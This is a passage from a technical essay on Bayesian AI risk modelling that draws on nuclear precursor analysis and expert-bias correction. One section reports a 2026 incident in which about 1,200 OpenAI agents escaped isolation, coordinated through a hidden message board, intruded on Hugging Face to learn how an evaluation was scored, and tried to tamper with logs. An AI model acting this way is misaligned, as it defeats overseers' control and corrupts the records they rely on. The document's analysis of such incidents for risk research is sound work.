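Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because dividing one period's count by another's cancels a constant reporting bias. They are right if the reporting probability stays constant, but in 2026 it probably did not.

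In July, the Loss of Control Observatory, a UK-funded project, recorded more than 300 reports of AI systems escaping control, lying or ignoring instructions. This was almost double the June number, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Chance alone would rarely produce such a jump, but publicity about AI agents can prompt people to report behaviour they would once have ignored.

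An analyst can use a prior to divide the increase between these explanations. If the analyst expects month-to-month changes with standard deviations of 0.2 for harm per use, 0.4 for reporting and 0.1 for use, all on a log scale, a doubling implies that harm per use rose by about 13% and reporting by about 66%. Swapping the standard deviations for harm per use and reporting also swaps these two results.

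A comparison group can reduce this dependence on the prior. Suppose a new law covers one type of incident, and reports of that type triple after it takes effect. If reports of a similar type outside the law rise by half over the same period, the law itself roughly doubled reporting (3/1.5). This assumes that harm, use and press attention grew equally for both types. To make this comparison for the New York and Illinois laws, analysts should record current counts of the incidents the laws will and will not cover before they take effect.

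Database growth is similarly ambiguous. The AIID added 108 incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026, and 148 from May to July. Some additions are old, such as a Kansas police stalking case from 2022 that editors added in September 2026. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that incidents receive more media attention than before but make up a smaller share of all AI news. It also finds that attention moves between topics, so stories about one kind of harm can decline even if the harm does not.

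### RiskLens and other uses of incident data

RiskLens helps a product team find past incidents that might recur in its own product. To build it, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o label incidents and 10,443 AI products by features such as technology, application and type of user. A model then scores each incident by how many features it shares with the product and how similar the descriptions are. A language model acting as judge rated RiskLens's recommendations above a generic baseline's in 86% of comparisons. After a study with 21 participants, they added 13 features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, and the figure rose to 91%.

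These results concern relevance, which GPT-4o also judged for the training data. RiskLens displays a likelihood for each risk, which users can adjust, but the researchers did not test whether these likelihoods match the frequency of later harm. Its data also cannot supply a rate, because the number of newly listed products is a poor measure of how much people use AI. The collection gained 346 incidents and 9,688 products in its first 18 months, then 1,688 incidents and 755 products in the next 20, so dividing incidents by products would suggest a sixtyfold increase in risk. RiskLens is more useful for finding missing pathways in a risk model and for choosing which incidents count as similar.

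*News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) builds probabilistic models from news reports and includes a proof-of-concept implementation. Probabilities estimated directly from news data need the same correction as counts. If two kinds of failure are equally common but the press covers 30% of one and 3% of the other, the first makes up 91% of the reports. An analyst who knows both coverage rates can reweight the reports, but with only the news data, the ratio between the two kinds of failure is as uncertain as the ratio between their coverage rates.

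## Learning from end-to-end outcomes and near misses

Even a corrected incident count describes only the final outcome of a series of steps. A ransomware loss means the attackers succeeded at every step, while a failed attack means they failed at one or more, often with no record of which. Experts gave their estimates for single steps, so an analyst has to work backwards from the outcome to update them.

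### How failed attempts link the steps

Suppose an attack has two independent steps, each with a success probability that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and ten attempts all fail. If the steps' success probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the likelihood of this result is (1 − p₁p₂)¹⁰.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Whole attack succeeds | Prior | Probability of ten failures | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
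| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% | 25% | 90% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% | 25% | 60% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% | 25% | 60% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 5.6% | 2.6% |

The chance that both steps have the high value falls from 25% to about 2.6%. The steps also become negatively dependent. The second step has a 9% chance of having the high value if the first has it, and a 40% chance if the first has the low value. Ten failures suggest that at least one step is hard, so if one is easy, the other is probably hard.

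The analyst can therefore no longer update or sample the nodes separately. Taken alone, each step has a 30% probability of having the high value. A simulation that drew the two independently would give both the high value in 9% of its runs, 3.5 times the correct frequency, and would put the average success rate at 4.9% instead of 3.8%. The error is worst in the upper tail of the losses, which comes from runs where every step is easy.

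A successful attack does not create this dependence, because the attackers must have passed both steps. Its likelihood is p₁ × p₂, so the analyst can add one success to each node. The analyst can also update each node separately after failures if someone recorded where each attempt stopped. Suppose four of the ten attempts passed the first step and none passed the second. The first node then has four successes in ten trials, and the second has none in four. The estimate for the whole attack becomes 6.5%, higher than the 3.8% from the outcomes alone, because the first step is probably easy and only four attempts tested the second.

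If only the outcomes are known, the analyst can reuse a simulation of the kind SaferAI runs. After n failures, the analyst weights each run by (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the product of that run's step probabilities, and keeps the run's values together. The weighted runs then have the right dependence between step probabilities, however many steps there are. This also works with a prior in which an AI system that is good at one step is probably good at the others. The failures weaken that positive dependence and may reverse it.

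We learn little about a long chain of steps from a few failed attempts. In the earlier example of five steps that each work 60% of the time, there is a 45% chance that ten attempts would all fail.

### Combining tests of parts and of whole systems

Reliability engineers often have many tests of components and few of the complete system. They connect the two with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would make the system fail. In 1990, Harry Martz and Ray Waller published a method that works up the tree from the components to the system. The analyst first updates the prior for each component's reliability with that component's tests, then calculates the mean and variance these results imply for the system's reliability. The analyst then finds a beta distribution with the same mean and variance and updates it with the system tests.

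If two attack steps each have the prior Beta(2, 8), as in the earlier ransomware example, the product of their success probabilities has a mean of 4.0% and a standard deviation of 3.7%. Beta(1.08, 25.8) has approximately the same mean and standard deviation. Updating it on ten failures of the whole attack gives Beta(1.08, 35.8), with a mean of 2.9%. The exact posterior mean is 3.0%, so the approximation introduces very little error here.

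This method does not use system tests to update the estimates for components, but a fully Bayesian version that Michael Hamada and colleagues published in 2004 does. It calculates one joint posterior for all levels of the fault tree, and in the example it would lower each step's mean from 20% to 17.6%. The data from different levels must not overlap, so an attempt that counts as a test of the whole attack cannot also count as a test of its steps.

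Hamada and colleagues also used the joint model to decide which level to test next. For the two-step attack, five failures at one step would lower the estimate for the whole attack to 2.7%, a larger drop than ten failures of the whole attack would produce. Testing single steps is therefore more efficient if the model is right, but only tests of the whole attack can reveal that the model is missing something.

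Nuclear analysts have made such comparisons at several levels. The NRC reports in its PRA FAQ that component estimates from operating records generally agree with the values used in risk models. For whole safety systems, the two kinds of estimate were reasonably consistent for four of the five system types compared, and the fifth had too little data. Agreement is much harder to find for core damage, the end of the chain.

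### Predicted and observed core damage

In *Beware of the Assumptions*, a talk he gave as an NRC commissioner, Apostolakis (2014) reports that PRAs for 61 US reactors give an average core damage frequency of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or about one in 21,000 reactor-years. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) finds a higher rate worldwide, with eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or one in about 1,900. These include Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) shows how much such differences matter. For a fleet of 400 reactors, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year means a major accident every 25 years, and a rate of 10⁻⁶ means one every 2,500 years.

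Raju tests the manufacturers' predictions for three newer designs. With a flat prior, eight accidents give the posterior Gamma(9, 15,247). Under this posterior, the probability that the true rate is as low as the 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ predicted for the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR) is 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Counting Fukushima as a single accident raises this to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. If reactors have also become steadily safer, by up to a factor of 50, the probability rises to 10⁻¹¹.

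These tiny probabilities are weaker evidence than they seem. No EPR had started operating by 2012, so the calculation tests whether older reactors had the EPR's predicted rate, and the manufacturer never claimed they did. Allowing for improvement does not solve this, because the predicted rate is about 700 times lower than the historical average, and a steady improvement by a factor of 50 could make today's rate only about 12 times lower than that average. The prior therefore ruled out the manufacturer's figure almost by itself.

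A fairer test compares the US predictions with the US record of one core-damage accident in 3,839 reactor-years. At the predicted rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident is 17%, so the record does not contradict the PRAs. If an analyst had used that rate as the median of a lognormal prior with an error factor of 10, the single accident would have raised the median to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. But a rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ is too low to describe the worldwide record, because it would produce six or more accidents in 15,247 reactor-years only about once in 10,000 times.

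In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) use the PRAs as a prior. A 1990 NRC study of five plants found an average frequency of 8.9 × 10⁻⁵, which they approximate as Gamma(1, 10,000). They count ten core melts, including some at early experimental reactors, and treat Fukushima as a single melt. They compare the estimates from four models just before and just after Fukushima.

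| Model | 2010 rate | 2011 rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, no prior | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 8% |
| Constant rate, PRA prior | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 8% |
| Steady time trend | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3-fold |
| Recent years count more | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 44-fold |

The assumption about how safety changes over time affects the result far more than the PRA prior does. The four models' estimates for 2011 differ by a factor of about 60, while adding the prior changes the result by about a third.

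The last model discounts old evidence by multiplying both gamma parameters by 0.814 each year before adding the new accidents and reactor-years, much like applying a power prior every year. An accident loses half its weight in three and a half years. By 2010 the nine earlier core melts together counted as about 0.025 of an accident, and Fukushima then added one full accident. This explains the 44-fold jump, although the paper's abstract describes the increase as tenfold.

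Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated the discount from the data and rejected the hypothesis that the accidents were independent. But half of their accidents happened before 1970, when few reactors existed, and steady improvement could also produce that pattern. In a later version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (2014), they found that independence fails when less serious events count as accidents. A memory of a few years seems too short for accidents decades apart.

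### Changing designs and missing pathways

Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors, past and present, as exchangeable. Apostolakis uses US presidents to illustrate the problem. Four assassinations in 211 years imply a risk of 1.9% a year, 48 times a firefighter's risk of dying at work, but nobody would use that figure for a modern president. After Three Mile Island, the NRC changed its requirements for backup feedwater, operator training and much else, so the accident is weak evidence about current plants.

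The result also depends on which reactors are pooled. Published estimates range from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. The highest uses only reactors with containments like those at Fukushima and counts the three accidents there as independent. The NRC points out that PRA estimates can differ by more than a factor of ten even among similar US reactors. It considers worldwide counts too coarse for regulatory decisions, but concedes that a large gap between the counts and the PRAs gives analysts reason to re-examine their models.

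The concession matters because repairs after an accident remove only the causes that the accident exposed. PRAs reflect current designs, as Apostolakis argues, but they cover only the accident sequences that analysts have thought of. Raju gives the example of Fukushima, where the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in a year would be about one in 100 billion.

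Predictions can fail even when the design has not changed. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 aircraft would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in the first 52,000. At the predicted rate, the chance of two or more such events in that time was about one in 70,000. The prediction and the data concerned the same aircraft, so pooling old designs with new ones cannot explain the mismatch.

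A missing pathway also distorts the update. If the model contains only the listed pathways, a surprisingly high number of incidents will raise the probabilities of their steps, even if the incidents followed a different one. The analyst can avoid this by adding a node for unlisted pathways or by multiplying the model's total by an uncertain error factor. The analyst then uses incidents that followed a listed pathway to update its steps, and the other incidents to update the new node or the error factor.

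### Scoring near misses

Core damage is too rare to provide much data, but parts of the chain of events that leads to it happen every year. In 1978, a committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study recommended analysing such events with the study's own methods. The NRC set up its accident sequence precursor programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong.

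NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines two scores. If an event such as a loss of offsite power has occurred, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken but was not needed during that time, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. For both scores, they mark whatever equipment failed as failed in the plant's risk model and give the rest its usual probability of failure.

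Suppose a plant has two emergency generators, one of which is broken. The other fails 3% of the time, and operators fail to restore power soon enough in 20% of cases. If the plant loses outside power, the score is 0.03 × 0.2, or 0.6%. Now suppose one generator is broken for a month and outside power stays on. If outside power fails once in 20 years on average, the chance of losing it in that month is about 0.4%. The score, after subtracting the risk with both generators available, is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the same fault scores about 250 times higher if outside power fails while the generator is broken.

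An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 10⁻⁶, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 10⁻³. A 2002 event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio has one of the highest scores since 1990, 6 × 10⁻³, because the reactor vessel head had degraded while emergency cooling equipment also had faults. Analysts look for such overlaps because two moderate faults at the same time can be far more dangerous than either alone. They can miss some, since plants don't usually file event reports when one of several redundant units fails.

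Nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), analysts examined 24 of them in detail and found nine precursors, and an inspection added a tenth. Over ten years there were 74 precursors and no significant overall trend. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk.

Adding the scores gives an estimate of the expected number of core-damage accidents, to which Davis-Besse contributes 0.006. This estimate is much steadier than a count of accidents, which is nearly always zero. It can also include events that such a count leaves out, such as the one at Fukushima Daini, which was hit by the 2011 tsunami but escaped core damage.

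However, the sum is not independent evidence for the risk model, because each score combines observed failures with the model's own probabilities for the remaining safeguards. If the model's reliability estimate for generators is too high, every score that depends on them will be too low. The programme observes how often chains begin and how far they get, and an analyst should update the nodes on those observations rather than on the scores. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* takes a related approach, treating severe accidents as lesser incidents that escalated and updating failure rates from priors based on engineering judgment.

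### What a score would need for AI

The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is an obvious candidate for such a score. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Greenblatt and two METR staff members found. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how an evaluation was scored.

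To score the intrusion as a near miss, analysts would first have to agree on what it nearly led to. Reactor analysts use core damage, a defined physical state, as their end point. For AI agents, the end point could be a given amount of financial damage, or agents that keep running on outside computers after their developer tries to stop them. The intrusion might score high for one of these and low for the other.

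They would also need a model of the safeguards that remained, and there is no standard one. Suppose the end point they choose is agents that the developer cannot stop. Using invented numbers, they might give a 5% chance that such agents would have sought lasting access, a 20% chance that nobody would have intervened in time, and a 30% chance that the attempt would then have worked. Multiplying these gives a score of 0.3%. If each number is uncertain by a factor of five either way, with independent errors, the 90% range for the score runs from about 0.02% to 5%. A ranking of incidents might still be useful, because an error in a shared safeguard's probability would affect all their scores.

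The lack of a worse outcome does not prove that the remaining safeguards work, because a safeguard can be credited with a success only if something tested it. If the agents wanted to know how the evaluation was scored and never sought lasting access, the incident provides no trials of the defences against lasting access. It is evidence that isolation can fail and that agents can then coordinate. But the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack count as far fewer than 700 independent trials, because they could read one another's messages.

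The data would have to include minor events. An unused hole in the isolation between agents would be the equivalent of a broken generator, and its score would depend on how long it lasted and how many agents ran in that time. US nuclear plants must report many such faults, but AI developers' reports are much less complete. Greenblatt also reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs, which can make records unreliable in a way that reactor analysts do not face. Developers would need to keep copies that the agents could not reach.

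Independent review would be harder too. NRC staff score the precursors, a second analyst checks them, and the plant has 30 days to comment. For the Hugging Face intrusion, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of activity. METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

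Investigators can keep useful records without an agreed score. For each incident, they could note which safeguards failed, which held under attack and which were never tested. The failures and successes would supply data for the corresponding nodes, and untested safeguards would keep their prior estimates.

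## Correcting expert estimates for bias

If no incident or test applies to a node, the expert's estimate stays in the risk model, and so does any bias in it. An analyst who knows how accurate similar past estimates were can correct for that bias. The usual method treats an estimate as a reading from an imperfect instrument, whose readings vary and may be consistently too high or too low.

### An estimate as a measurement

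The idea of using an expert's opinion as data in Bayes' theorem goes back to the 1960s and 1970s. *Combining Expert Judgments* (Morris, 1977) proves that an analyst should multiply a calibrated expert's distribution by the analyst's own prior. A calibrated expert's 90% ranges, for example, contain the truth 90% of the time. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (Clemen, 1986) objects that a later version of this rule cannot represent dependence between the analyst's view and the expert's. If both learned about an attack from the same report, multiplying their distributions counts the report twice.

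Mosleh and Apostolakis (1986), in *The Assessment of Probability Distributions from Expert Opinions*, gave risk analysts a practical model of expert error and applied it to the chance that earthquakes damage equipment. Estimates of rare events tend to be wrong by a factor, so the model for them uses logarithms:

ln x = ln θ + b + e  e ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here x is the estimate, θ the true value, b the bias and e the random error. A bias of 0.69 means that estimates are typically twice as high as the truth. Rearranging gives ln θ = ln x − b − e, so without other information ln θ has a mean of ln x − b and a variance of σ². If the analyst also has a normal prior for ln θ, with mean m and variance v, the weighted average used earlier for evaluation scores applies:

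corrected variance = 1/(1/v + 1/σ²)
corrected mean = w(ln x − b) + (1 − w)m  where w = v/(v + σ²)

*A Literature Review on the Use of Expert Opinion* (Ouchi, 2004) points out that this formula treats the analyst's prior exactly like another expert's estimate.

The same approach can reconcile inconsistent answers from one person. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) addresses this problem. Suppose an expert gives the two steps of an attack a 50% and a 40% chance, which implies 20% for the whole attack, but puts the whole attack at 10%. If all three answers have equal and independent errors on the log scale, the analyst divides each step's probability by 1.26, giving 40% and 32%, and multiplies the whole attack's by 1.26, giving 12.6%. SaferAI could use this calculation if it elicited total damage as well as the separate nodes.

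### Learning the bias from past estimates

To estimate b and σ, the analyst collects past estimates with known outcomes and calculates ln(estimate/outcome) for each. The average of these errors estimates b, and their standard deviation estimates σ.

Suppose five past estimates were 0.5, 2, 3, 4 and 8 times the outcome. The average log error is 0.91, which means the estimates were typically 2.5 times too high, and the standard deviation is 1.03. Correcting for this bias lowers a new estimate of ten attacks a year to four. However, the standard error of the bias is 1.03/√5, or 0.46, and the 95% interval for the bias runs from a factor of 0.7 to a factor of 9. Because that interval includes 1, the five past estimates do not establish that a bias exists.

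The corrected estimate has to include the uncertainty about b and σ. Its 90% range is 0.4 to 45 attacks a year, compared with 0.7 to 22 if the analyst knew both exactly. A lognormal with the same spread has a mean of about 7.6 attacks a year, so the correction lowers the median by 60% but the expected loss by only a quarter.

When events are rare, many outcomes are zero, and the logarithm of a ratio containing zero is undefined. Dropping those cases would leave mainly the ones in which something went wrong, which might lead an analyst to conclude that experts underestimate risk. Modeling the counts directly, as Poisson with a mean of θ times the exposure, avoids this problem and lets the analyst estimate b and σ from all the cases together.

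Corrections of this kind have had limited success in practice. Forrester, in *The Quality of Expert Judgment*, found that Bayesian formulas for recovering true values from expert estimates were moderately effective, but the corrected ranges were wide because the experts' errors varied so much.

### How accurate engineering estimates are

*A Meta-Data Informed Comparison of Expert Judgment Reliability* (Mosleh and Feldman, 2016) compared expert predictions with the true values in fields from nuclear power to volcanoes. The predictions included 529 of probabilities or frequencies and 6,106 of physical quantities such as times and masses.

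| Size of error | Probabilities and frequencies | Physical quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 or more | nearly 50% | 31% |
| Factor of 10 or more | about 20% | 8% |
| Factor of 1,000 or more | 2% | 1% |

For a probability or frequency, the true value had a 90% chance of lying between 0.02 and 36 times the estimate. The 80% range was much narrower, from 0.08 to 7 times. A lognormal fitted to the 80% range would put the 90% range at only about 0.04 to 13 times, so very large errors are more common than the standard lognormal model implies. The 529 predictions cover only nine topics, so they provide less evidence than 529 independent predictions would.

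Overall, the errors did not lean strongly in either direction. Experts' estimates were too high by a factor of ten or more in 11% of cases and too low by that much in 8%. When the true value was around one in 100,000, however, experts had nearly a 60% chance of being wrong by a factor of ten, and their estimates were usually too high.

This does not justify dividing every very small estimate by ten, because the analyst knows the estimate and not the true value. Even a well-calibrated expert will look biased when someone sorts cases by their true values. Suppose an expert gives 1% for many components whose failure probabilities range from 0.1% to 10%, with as many above 1% as below. The estimates will be too high for the most reliable components and too low for the least reliable. To learn whether 1% needs correcting, the analyst has to look at every case in which the expert said 1%.

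Individual engineering cases also show errors in both directions. Boeing's estimate for its 787 batteries was too low by a factor of nearly 400, while the 1975 median for small pipe breaks now looks too high. Aerospace engineers have proposed opposite corrections. Some recommend multiplying a best-case failure rate by 10 or 20 because designers are optimistic, and others adjust estimates downward because experts' estimated failure rates usually exceed observed rates.

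### Why analysts widened the Reactor Safety Study's ranges

An expert can be right on average and still be overconfident. Several nuclear probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) of the early 1980s took component failure rates from the Reactor Safety Study but widened its ranges, partly to compensate for what analysts called "overvaluation bias" in the expert estimates. *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses* (Martz, 1984) describes and criticises the practice. Analysts usually treated the study's 5th and 95th percentiles as the 20th and 80th, in effect assuming that its 90% ranges contained the true failure rate only 60% of the time.

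Martz proposed estimating the variation between experts from the data instead. In one case, this justified raising the 5% in each tail to 12% at most. In another, the usual procedure gave a distribution more than a hundred times broader than the data-based one. For a component with an error factor of 10, the choice has these effects:

| Probability in each tail of the original range | Error factor | Mean divided by median |
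|---|---|---|
| 5% (original study) | 10 | 2.7 |
| 12% (Martz's maximum in one case) | 25 | 6.8 |
| 20% (usual widening) | 90 | 42 |

Widening the range leaves the median unchanged, but it raises the mean sixteenfold in this example. An analyst who widens a range out of caution should therefore check how the expected loss changes.

Variation between experts cannot reveal overconfidence they all share, so Martz's criticism does not settle how much widening is enough. To detect shared overconfidence, the analyst needs to compare the experts' estimates with known outcomes. In a reliability assessment for Australia's Department of Defence, the average expert's 90% ranges contained the true value only 36% of the time, so even the usual widening would have been too small.

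### Correlated errors among experts

More experts make an average more precise, but much less so if they make the same mistakes. They may have similar training, read the same reports or persuade one another in discussion. If each of n experts has error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n
equivalent number of independent experts = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

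Nine experts with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent experts. Adding experts cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is two. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Winkler (1981) had already found the combined distribution quite sensitive to dependence in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*.

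If σ is 1, the 90% range for the average of nine independent experts extends a factor of 1.7 either way. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it extends a factor of 3.4. The analyst cannot detect this correlation from the answers to a single question, because a shared error moves all the answers together. An analyst who estimated σ from the spread between experts would get about 0.7 instead of 1 and, assuming independence, would report a standard error of 0.24 when the true one is 0.75.

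It helps to split the error of expert i on question j into three parts:

ln xᵢⱼ = ln θⱼ + b + cⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The bias b is the same on every question, c is the error that the experts share on a given question, and e is each expert's individual error. Consulting more experts reduces the effect of e. The bias b can be estimated from past outcomes, but only if they come from enough different questions for the c terms to average out.

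### A correction from the wet-lab forecasts

The forecasts for Active Site's trial seem to offer a way to correct expert estimates about AI. The median forecast was about 1.8 times too high for the group with only the internet and 5.2 times too high for the group with AI. The average of the two log errors is 1.12, or a factor of 3.1.

The same respondents gave a median probability of 0.3% for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Dividing by 3.1 would lower this to 0.1%, a larger change than the respondents made after learning the trial's result. But if the analyst has just two past errors and uses the same method as in the example with five, the 90% range for the corrected figure is about 0.0003% to 30%.

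Even that calculation treats the two errors as independent, although the unexpected difficulty of the tasks lowered success in both groups. The baseline error counts twice, because the forecast for the AI group combines an error of 1.8 in the baseline with an error of 2.9 in the effect of AI. Active Site's planning figures were too high by factors of 2.9 and 7.8, but they concern the same tasks, so they add little evidence about bias in estimates for other tasks.

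The true rate is also uncertain. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a rate from about 2% to 15%, which includes the forecast of 12%. The correction depends on whom the analyst asks, too, since the same calculation gives a factor of about 2 for the superforecasters and 6 for the virologists.

The trial can still count as one observation of bias on similar questions. Suppose the analyst expected no bias before the trial, with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the log scale, and allowed a standard deviation of 1 for errors specific to one trial. The trial gets a weight of 0.49/(0.49 + 1), or 33%, and the correction factor shrinks from 3.1 to about 1.4. A forecast that 10% of novices will succeed in another laboratory study becomes 7%, with a 90% range from 1% to 46%.

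### AI forecasts that were too low

On benchmarks, forecasters have tended to err the other way. Parry and colleagues note that AI systems' scores have exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In another of the institute's surveys, most experts did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

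A correction based on the wet-lab trial would have made such forecasts worse. Dividing the superforecasters' 2.3% by 3.1 would have given 0.7% for something that then happened. Forecasters seem to have underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests and overestimated how much those systems would help novices in a laboratory. The evidence for this pattern is thin, because it comes from one trial and a few well-known misses, and people remember forecasts that failed badly.

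If the pattern is real, using a single bias for all AI forecasts would be misleading, because errors in opposite directions would nearly cancel out. An analyst could instead give each type of question its own bias and draw these biases from a common distribution, as in the hierarchical models for plants. A type with no resolved forecasts would then have an expected bias close to the overall average, with a wide range. The questions that SaferAI asked its experts do not closely resemble either a laboratory trial or a mathematics contest.

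### From answerable questions to rare catastrophes

Analysts usually measure an expert's calibration by asking seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know. Roger Cooke's classical model uses the results to weight experts. Each expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for every seed quantity. As Ouchi explains, the analyst then calculates the probability that a calibrated expert would do worse by chance, multiplies it by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and uses the product as the expert's weight. Experts below a cut-off get no weight.

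If an expert's 90% ranges contain 12 of 20 answers, with half the misses on each side, the calibration score is about 0.006. With the same proportions on ten questions, it would be about 0.10, so a short test may not detect even severe overconfidence. Weighting also cannot remove a bias that all the experts share, because it only chooses among their distributions.

The method would be pointless if differences in experts' performance were just luck. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) tested this on 49 studies by randomly scrambling the expert panels, and found that the performance differences in the original panels were too large to be explained by chance. This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others on questions from their own field.

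Experts' calibration on seed questions could carry over to catastrophes if overconfidence is a general habit. Someone whose ranges are too narrow on twenty questions will probably make them too narrow on the next. The gap between seed questions and catastrophes is also smaller than it looks, because analysts building risk models ask experts about single steps with probabilities such as 20%, for which they can find comparable seed questions.

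Seed questions mostly concern physical quantities, while catastrophe estimates are probabilities. Mosleh and Feldman found that estimates of probabilities were about twice as likely to be badly wrong as estimates of physical quantities. Experts also get no feedback on catastrophes. Ten years without a major outbreak has a probability of 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 99% if it is 0.1%, so experience cannot correct an expert who mistakes one risk for the other.

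The wet-lab survey allows a limited comparison. Parry and colleagues scored respondents on 12 questions with known outcomes and examined the top 15, of whom ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. The middle half of their outbreak forecasts ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%, a factor of more than 70. These respondents had predicted the laboratory results well but still disagreed widely about the outbreak, so at most a few of them can be right.

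Carrying over the size of past errors but not their direction also has a drawback. Applying Mosleh and Feldman's 90% range to the forecast of 0.3% gives 0.006% to 11%, which is probably too wide for the median of 77 people's forecasts, since some of their individual errors cancel. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, its mean is about 2.5%. For a single event, the mean is the probability that matters for decisions, so widening the range would raise the estimated risk about eightfold without any new evidence about outbreaks. An analyst who finds 2.5% implausible should put the reason into the model as a prior for θ, which would narrow the upper tail.

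## When experts have already seen the evidence

Bayes' theorem assumes that the prior does not already reflect the data used to update it. An expert who has read about a test result has usually adjusted their view already, so an analyst who updates that view on the same result counts the evidence twice.

Suppose testers send 20 dangerous requests to an AI system, and its safety filter misses one. An expert who started from a flat prior and read the test report now has a Beta(2, 20) distribution for the filter's miss rate. The analyst treats this distribution as a prior and updates it with the same test result.

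| Stage | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert before the test | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 29 points | 95% |
| Expert after reading the report | Beta(2, 20) | 9.1% | 6.0 points | 21% |
| After the analyst's update | Beta(3, 39) | 7.1% | 3.9 points | 15% |

Counting the test twice moves the mean by only two points, a third of the expert's standard deviation, but it also makes the estimate falsely precise, which matters more. If the prior and the data are both normal, using a result a second time moves the mean by at most 17% of the distance between the prior mean and the result, while the standard deviation can fall by up to 29%. This also makes later updates too small. If the filter then misses five of 20 new requests, the estimate should rise to 17%, but an analyst who counted the first test twice gets only 13%.

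Medical analysts face this problem when they ask doctors how long patients will survive after a trial has ended, because many of the doctors know the trial's results. In *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes* (2025), guidance for the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, Oakley, Ren and colleagues write that an analyst who questions such an expert has in effect "elicited a posterior". If updating the expert's distribution on the same data changes it, the analyst has counted the data twice.

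### Why AI experts have usually seen the results

Developers publish evaluations when they release AI systems, companies issue threat reports, and the press covers major incidents. Anyone who advises on AI agents in late 2026 will almost certainly know about the Hugging Face intrusion. Their estimate of how often agents escape isolation already reflects it, so the analyst can't also add it to the count for that node.

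Elicitation procedures can add to the overlap between what experts have seen and the data later used to update their estimates. Murray and colleagues describe giving experts base rates, incident reports and similar past cases before they estimate. This should make the answers better informed, but an analyst can no longer use those reports to update them. Each question also assumes a benchmark level, so the answers already reflect it. When a language model simulates the experts, the analyst may not be able to list what the model was trained on.

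Oakley and colleagues recommend against excluding experts who know the data, even though this would avoid the problem, because it could leave too few suitable experts for the exercise to be credible. Where feasible, they would exclude experts who have already seen a statistical model's extrapolations, which may anchor their estimates too strongly. For an AI risk model, that would mean not showing experts the model's output before they give their estimates.

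### Evidence that several experts share

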